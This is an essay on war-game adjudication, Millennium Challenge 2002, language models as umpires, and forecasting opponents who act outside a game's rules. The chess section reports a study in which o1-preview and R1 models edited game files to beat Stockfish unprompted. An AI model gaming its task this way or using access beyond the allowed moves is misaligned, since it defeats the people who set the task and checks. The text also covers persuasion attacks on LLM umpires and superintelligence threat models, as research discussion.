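In a third kind of war game, the *matrix game*, players argue about what a move would achieve. Chris Engle invented it, and it is unrelated to the payoff tables of game theory. In Turnitsa's description, a player gives reasons why an action should succeed, the opponents give reasons why it shouldn't, and the referee sets a probability and rolls dice. Red might argue that the millpond is full after a week of rain and that the meadow lies below the stream. Blue might reply that its sentries would see the corporal. If the referee puts the chance at 60%, Red needs 9 or more on a 20-sided die.

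Some matrix games let everyone set the odds. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, summarises a method by the war gamer Tom Mouat in which all participants estimate the probability independently and reveal their figures at the same time. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, so if five people choose 20%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the chance is 60%. Mouat also records how far apart the figures are, because disagreement about a move can be a useful finding.

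| | Rigid | Free | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a move in the same situation | same result, or same odds if there are dice | may change with the umpire | may change with the arguments and with whoever sets the odds |
| Where bias can enter | in the tables | in each ruling | in the arguments and the odds |
| A move nobody foresaw | no result until somebody adds a rule | a result straight away | a result after a debate |
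| What players may learn instead of the subject | the tables | the umpire's opinions | how to win an argument |

In a free or matrix game, a player can introduce new facts along with a new move. For example, nobody had recorded how full the millpond was until Red brought it up. But somebody still has to think of the mill, and even a good umpire doesn't help a player who is unaware of it.

Stephen Downes-Martin, whose work on war games Epstein draws on, argues that an umpire is the dominant player rather than an impartial controller, because the umpire's rulings create the situation that everyone else responds to. He recommends analysing the umpire's behaviour like any other player's. The same reasoning applies to whoever writes the tables for a rigid game. The tables are set before play and are the same for both sides, but in Meckel's example, leaving out morale still favoured the attacker.

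Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, who work at the US Army War College, describe in *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025) how a game's rules can distract students from its subject. The college's earlier games had strict rules and laborious adjudication, and produced mixed results. A freer game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan let students concentrate on planning the campaign. The teachers who ran it judged it a success, though they didn't measure what students learned.

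Free games have sometimes predicted well. Before 1914 the German and Russian general staffs each used one to study a campaign in East Prussia, and they reached similar conclusions. According to Schuurman, the German victory at Tannenberg has been credited partly to the Germans, unlike the Russians, using these lessons to prepare.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, an exercise that Congress had ordered. It combined live troops with computer simulations and involved more than 13,500 people at 25 locations. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an account by an analyst at the command, reports that the exercise cost $250 million and linked 42 models and simulations. The command wanted to assess *rapid decisive operations*, a plan for ending conflicts quickly by combining detailed knowledge of the enemy with military,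 diplomatic and economic pressure. The hypothesis was that an American force in 2007 could carry out such operations against a determined enemy.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, Red. He set out his objections in a report dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

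Van Riper knew that Blue, the American side, could intercept electronic communications. Red therefore sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and used flashing lights from control towers instead of radio when aircraft were about to take off. The control group, which ran the exercise and adjudicated its moves, used a computer model to work out how Blue's attacks affected Red's communications. The group's staff believed that once Red lost certain parts of its network, it would switch to mobile and satellite phones. They had effectively left couriers off the list of Red's possible actions, although the information was in Blue's own database. According to Van Riper, the staff changed their minds only after detailed briefings.

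Blue issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles from land, sea and air. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had based its figures on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

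His report records further limits on Red over the following days:

- On 29 July, the rules for night fighting changed for the second time in two days. Blue's ground forces could now start a fight at night, but Red's could not.
- On the same day, the exercise director began giving instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. They included which air-defence radars to leave on so that Blue could attack them.
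- The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons because this didn't fit the character of the Red commander. Van Riper replied that the character he had been given clearly included a willingness to use them. The control group refused a second request because Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise.
- On 5 August, the control group told Red to script the surrender of two of four disputed islands, because Blue couldn't gather enough forces to attack all four.

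General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, had practical reasons for continuing after the fleet was lost. Live troops, including paratroopers, had left their normal training to take part in a landing that had to happen within a 36-hour window. He told Zenko he didn't have much choice. Before the event, he had called it an experiment and said he expected some things to fail, as DVIDS reported in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. At a Pentagon briefing afterwards, quoted in *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), he repeated that it was "first and foremost" an experiment.

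The simulated losses were also open to doubt. A later check found that the way the simulations were linked prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired naval officer who had assessed the damage recalculated the losses without the hits from air-launched missiles. By Van Riper's account, this saved one ship, a cruiser, so the flaw didn't explain Blue's defeat. Other errors favoured Blue. It fired 67 more defensive missiles than it could have had in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Van Riper concluded that nobody should rely on Blue's apparent success in missile defence.

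Refloating the ships was a reasonable way to keep thousands of people training, and the control group could have recorded the defeat before restarting. The later scripting is harder to defend. Kernan had promised "free play" and said that Red could win, though he later told reporters that he regretted the phrase. Once the organisers were choosing Red's moves, the results could no longer show that Blue's methods worked against a determined enemy. The command's final report, which Zenko quotes, acknowledged that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Myers nonetheless reports that most participants considered the exercise a success. The command recommended immediate investment in some of the concepts, though it also found that American forces couldn't yet carry out such operations on the scale it wanted.

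The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (October 2002) noted that the first public accounts relied on leaks. Zenko's account is much fuller, but it still differs from Van Riper's original report in several places.

| | Zenko, 2015 | Van Riper's report, August 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Small boats | swarms of explosive speedboats attacked alongside the missiles | small boats had "minimal effects" |
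| Ship losses | 19 ships sunk | separates ships destroyed from ships out of action |
| Night rules | neither side could start an attack | from 29 July, Blue could on land and Red could not |
| Red's command | Van Riper stepped down after six days | the director's instructions replaced his |

The often-repeated claim that the attack took five or ten minutes comes from what Van Riper said later.

### Language models as umpires

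*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) divides war games into two kinds. In a *quantitative* game, players choose from fixed types of move, and the rules determine the consequences. In a *qualitative* game, players can describe any action that would be possible in real life. Programs had long been able to play quantitative games, but they could not play qualitative ones until language models could interpret a free-form move and describe its result.

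Hogan and Brennen built a system called Snow Globe, in which language models can act as players, umpire, or both. The umpire receives every player's plan and writes an account of what happens next. Adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to produce events that no player had planned, such as riots. The umpire's most common mistakes were repeating itself from one move to the next and inventing plans that the players hadn't made.

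Hogan and Brennen also simulated a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once with two peaceful leaders, four times with one peaceful and one aggressive leader, and 14 times with two aggressive ones. This shows that the system responds sensibly to the leaders' characters, but the frequencies don't predict anything about real crises, as they warn. One objection, made in a War on the Rocks commentary (2026), is that war games exist to study how people think, so games without human players don't serve their purpose.

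In the Taiwan game at the War College, teachers decided the outcome of large battles, and a language model estimated the losses and wrote a report. The teachers had to correct details the model invented. *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial by the NATO Joint Warfare Centre, which found that a war game run entirely by AI had a coherent story but serious procedural failures. Giving the AI the rules in a more structured format helped it follow them and made its rulings clearer.

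An umpire who can interpret any move can also be persuaded to make a bad ruling. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested 22 language models as referees in a horror role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll. Each action came in four versions, and the table shows how often the models were wrong.

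| How the player describes the action | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| plainly | 3.6% |
| playing down the risk | 6.8% |
| claiming expertise | 9.6% |
| giving a plausible but irrelevant reason | 17.1% |

GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 8.3% on plain descriptions to 43.1% on those with plausible but irrelevant reasons. Almost all the mistakes were lenient. On average, the models let players skip 9.3% of the rolls they should have made, but required an unnecessary roll 0.08% of the time. Newer models were not reliably better, although the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested improved on their predecessors. The effects of wording are hard to separate from those of the situations' difficulty, since errors averaged 17% on examples written by Gemini and 2% on those written by GPT-5.4.

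One of the supposedly irrelevant reasons was that a wall would be easy to climb because its bricks had rough edges. In a matrix game, this would be a legitimate argument and should raise the odds. The umpire has to give a good argument some weight without treating it as proof.

Epstein measured how consistent such umpires are. He took 378 actions from nine games with scripted players, along with each player's claimed chance of success and the arguments for and against. He kept the die rolls fixed, so only the umpire could cause a different outcome. His rigid rule turned the player's claim into a target on a 20-sided die and adjusted it for the number of arguments on each side. With a claimed chance of 60%, three arguments for and one against, the player needs to roll 7 or more, a 70% chance.

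This formula works for every possible move, including the sluice, because it ignores what the move is. But it contains no knowledge of the subject, and a player can improve the odds just by claiming better ones.

Under Epstein's *semi-rigid* method, a language model started from the formula's result and could adjust it. Under his free method, the model set the difficulty itself. He then had each model judge the same actions again.

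| Outcomes that changed on a second judgement | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under the free method, replacing one model with the other changed 17.5% of outcomes, only slightly more than asking the same model twice did. Epstein didn't test whether human umpires would be more consistent.

He also tried a panel of four models and used the median of their estimates. Compared with the rigid rule, the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Successes rose by only eight overall, so most of the changes don't show in the success rate. Mouat's practice of recording disagreement didn't help here, because the panel's rulings were no more likely to differ from the rigid rule's when its members were far apart. The models could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

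These changes can affect the conclusions drawn from a game. One conclusion of the original exercise, that a new generation of AI agents would resume its predecessors' work, depended on 15 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rigid rule and in all nine under the panel. That number changed whenever a model judged the games a second time. Another conclusion, which depended on 190 rulings, held in all nine games under every umpire and changed in only one game when the models judged again.

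*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) compares a specialised model with three human umpires on 500 decisions from 25 historical war games. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.89 on average, within the range of 0.84 to 0.92 among the humans, and it was at least ten times faster. Agreement doesn't make a ruling correct, because umpires may share a mistaken assumption, as the staff of Millennium Challenge did when they expected Red to use its phones.

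## Predicting an opponent who is not confined to the rules

The staff of Millennium Challenge misjudged Red because they had effectively left couriers off the list of its options. A forecaster watching a chess game has a complete list of the players' options only if they do nothing except move their pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Logical game* calls this *logical chess*, in which the universe contains only a board and two players, and the rules are unbreakable laws of physics. In *real-world chess*, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they aren't looking. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, introduced the distinction for thought experiments about what a very capable agent could do.

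Tournament chess falls between the two. The international chess federation's competition rules, the *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2022), attach consequences to several actions that don't exist in logical chess.

| Action | Logical chess | Tournament chess |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a bishop along a rank | impossible | the arbiter restores the position and gives the opponent two minutes; a second illegal move normally loses the game |
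| Distracting the opponent with noise | doesn't exist | a penalty, from a warning to expulsion |
| Carrying a phone | doesn't exist | normally loss of the game |

In rapid chess games without close supervision, an illegal move stands if neither the arbiter nor the opponent objects before the opponent's next move. A program that considers only legal moves could therefore fail to predict a position in an official game. According to the preface to the Laws, they "cannot cover all possible situations", and the arbiter must use judgement where they don't, much as Verdy's umpire decided the results of battles.

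### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky calls real-world chess a *rich domain*. A domain is rich, relative to the people trying to predict what happens in it, if it meets two conditions:

- it has too many strategies, with too little pattern to them, for those people to search through all the best ones;
- what they know about how it works doesn't let them easily rule out particular events, or show that an agent can't reach a particular goal.

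Noughts and crosses, as a logical game, meets neither condition. Logical chess meets the first but largely fails the second, because the rules prevent a great deal. For example, a bishop always stays on squares of the same colour, and a king and one knight can't checkmate a lone king. In real-world chess, a player can pick up the bishop and put it anywhere.

The related idea of cognitive uncontainability describes an agent rather than a domain. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable for us in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play. The same program is containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock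 over the board. An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than the forecaster, if it searches among strategies that people find hard to think about.

In the *strong* form, we wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if someone showed it to us. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the 10th century who wants to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. Even if they saw the exact plans of an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature. Adding the air conditioner to their list of available actions wouldn't help, since their consequence function would give the wrong result for it.

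### The argument from unlisted moves

These ideas support an argument against trusting limits that a forecaster has worked out from a list:

1. A real situation contains more ways to bring about a result than any list of moves records.
2. A more capable opponent will find some that the forecaster didn't list.
3. So a limit on what the opponent can achieve is unsafe if it comes from the list.

A forecaster can treat the value of an opponent's best listed action as the most the opponent can get if the list is complete. Otherwise, that value is a minimum, because extra actions can raise the value of the opponent's best option but can't lower it. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a person who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only if the player can't turn some transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand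 dollars to punch the person in the face.

### Which actions can reach the world

The first premise is true of most situations, but not every agent can use every route. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and she has no fixed set of buttons for acting on it. Research on agents that learn from rewards typically assumes well-defined channels like Alexei's screen and controller, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

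Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is in the same situation as Alexei. It returns a move, and other software plays the move if it is legal. However strong Stockfish becomes, it can't take the opponent's rook off the board between turns. A forecaster can therefore rely on the list of legal moves to know what Stockfish might do, because the other software won't play anything else.

A legal move can have effects that the rules don't mention, because a person has to respond to it. A grandmaster may choose an objectively weak trap because this particular opponent is likely to miss it. The physical equipment may also carry signals in ways that nobody intended. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an automated search for a way of connecting transistors that would make them oscillate. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers instead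 of generating its own oscillation. The designers' model of the circuit had left out radio waves, so the search could produce this result without any intent to escape the model.

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, gave language models a much wider interface. The models were told to beat the chess engine Stockfish and could run commands on the computer that stored the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to alter the game's files or otherwise bypass normal play in 37% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11%, both without any suggestion that they do so. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. o1-preview won about 6% of its games this way, against an opponent it had almost no chance of beating legally.

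### Whether a capable opponent will use them

The second premise combines three claims: that the opponent can find an unlisted action, can carry it out and will choose to. Skill at the game doesn't guarantee any of these. Stockfish plays far better than o1-preview but can't edit a file. Grandmasters could easily think of bribing an opponent, but most never offer a bribe.

A guarantee has to cover every unlisted action the opponent could take, however unlikely, whereas a prediction can weigh those actions by how likely they are. The organiser of a chess tournament may expect nobody to cheat and still search the players for phones, because they want the prize to be safe even if they are wrong.

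Even an idealised forecaster can lack a model of an opponent as capable as itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers an infinite class of environments that computer programs can describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens it to a person playing a video game from outside. No computer program can run AIXI, so an environment that contains another AIXI isn't in the class it considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains.

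### Limits that don't come from a list

A forecaster who can't list all of an opponent's possible actions can sometimes still show that a result is out of reach, by finding a requirement or constraint that applies to every action. In logical chess, for example, a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. This follows from how bishops move, so nobody has to check every game.

Resources can also limit a much stronger player. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish 14 after removing some of its pieces. An online calculator put titotal's chess rating at about 1,100, compared with an estimated 3,549 for Stockfish. With equal pieces, that gap implies that titotal would win roughly one game in 1.3 million.

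| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| its queen | 10 | about 90% |
| two bishops | 4 | about 50% |
| a rook | about 50 | about 2% |

The samples are small, especially for the bishops, but the result for the queen is clear. titotal often failed to foresee Stockfish's tricks but still won by exchanging pieces until the extra queen decided the game. Counting material is only a rough guide, however. A rook is usually counted as worth just one point less than two bishops, but it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually recovered most of the difference.

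The experiment used logical chess, so Stockfish couldn't put its queen back on the board. titotal acknowledges that real conflicts allow secrets, new technology and betrayal, which favour the more intelligent side, and that the difference in resources may be far larger than a queen. The experiment shows that the cleverer side doesn't always win, but not how large an advantage would be enough to beat it outside chess.

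Physics provides firmer limits. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

5¹² ≈ 244 million

which turns an error the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, into one of about two centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper. Measuring the ball's position five times more accurately makes only one more bounce predictable. No amount of intelligence changes this. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue more generally against assuming that an arbitrarily intelligent agent would have practically unlimited power.

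*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people. Both claims can be true, as a pinball table shows. Nobody can foresee where a freely bouncing ball will go, but someone who lifts the glass can put it wherever they like. Heninger's limit on predicting the ball constrains the player only if the player cannot move the ball directly.

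*Strong uncontainability* argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. This is a safe conclusion even about chemical reactions nobody has tried, but it doesn't show that the agent can't get gold, because it could buy some. A limit is most useful to a forecaster if it applies to every way of reaching the result, such as a minimum amount of energy that any method would need.

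### Predicting the result without the moves

A forecaster can also predict success without knowing how it will happen. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because the friend wants to get there, drives well and knows the city. Someone can similarly expect Garry Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster, even if they would guess the same next move for either player.

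*Vingean uncertainty* makes this point more precise by comparing the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary one called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and the best you can do is give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you gave to Deep Blue's. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has found something you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you expect to win sooner. Your forecasts of the result differ because Deep Blue chooses moves for their effect on the result, which the probabilities of individual moves leave out.

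AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, applies this reasoning to a conflict between people and a superintelligence. We can't say which moves Magnus Carlsen would use to beat us, but we know we would lose, and the site argues that a superintelligence could likewise win in a way we can't foresee. The comparison correctly shows that an opponent can be dangerous even if nobody can describe its plan. But we can predict Carlsen's win partly because both players start from equal positions and we have records of thousands of games. titotal's games show how unequal starting positions affect that prediction, and we have no comparable record of conflicts with a superintelligence.

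Forecasts of results have their own limits on which states of the world they consider. The friend may be a superb driver, but the visitor will miss the flight if the only road to the airport has flooded.

### How much weight an unlisted move deserves

The possibility of a move nobody has thought of is not enough to reject a forecast, because it can be raised against any forecast, including that a chess program will beat a child or that a colleague will come to work tomorrow. A small calculation shows what else someone raising this objection has to provide.

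Suppose the favourite wins with probability p if both sides keep to the listed actions, and let q be the probability that an unlisted action decides the result. The favourite's overall chance of winning lies between

(1 – q)p and (1 – q)p + q

depending on which side the unlisted actions help. With p at 0.95, the range is as follows.

| q | Favourite's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93.1% to 95.1% |
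| 0.5 | 47.5% to 97.5% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% |

An objection that puts no limit on q leaves the full range from 0% to 100%, so a useful objection needs a reason for a particular size of q. One such reason is Bondarenko and colleagues' finding that o1-preview won about 6% of games in their set-up through unlisted actions. A specific route, such as access to the file that records the position, would also be a reason. The objection should cover both sides, because the favourite and an arbiter may also have unlisted actions.

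Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related demand of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence. They argue that a theory is in effect unfalsifiable if its only testable predictions are about future superintelligent systems, not earlier ones. They give the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be plotting to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

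This rule works well for coworkers, whose motives and past behaviour are familiar. It is less reliable for an opponent that has only recently gained the means to do harm, because a clean record is weak evidence of how it will act when it has new opportunities. A forecaster can still look at what the same kind of opponent did when it had a smaller opportunity, and the chess study provides evidence of this kind.

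### Stating the closure and adding a move

A forecast is easier to check if it specifies the closed model it relies on. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), which uses chess engines to measure the errors of language models, does this. Its reference world is "abstracted engine chess" rather than the human sport, and it treats the engines' judgements as a good guide rather than the truth, since chess remains unsolved. Its results are therefore about reasoning on the board, not about whether a model would go outside the rules by editing a file.

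The next step is to add one action to the model and check whether the conclusion still holds, because an available action can change the prediction for a game even if nobody takes it. For example, the forecast that Stockfish will beat titotal from equal positions uses a closed model in which both sides make only legal moves, choose them without help and start with all their pieces.

| Added action | Does Stockfish still win? |
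|---|---|
| titotal makes a distracting noise | yes, because Stockfish receives only moves |
| titotal copies the moves of another strong engine | doubtful; a draw becomes quite likely |
| titotal removes Stockfish's queen before the start | probably not |

The forecaster now knows that noise in the room doesn't matter, but that the forecast depends on someone watching for phones and checking the starting position. The test works only with actions that someone has thought of, so it helps to ask for suggestions from a person who would like the forecast to fail. For an action nobody can name, the forecaster can still work out how large its effect would have to be to reverse the conclusion, as Jones could with his "something else" column. With an unnamed advantage worth a pawn, titotal would still lose to Stockfish, but one worth a queen would probably be enough to prevent that.
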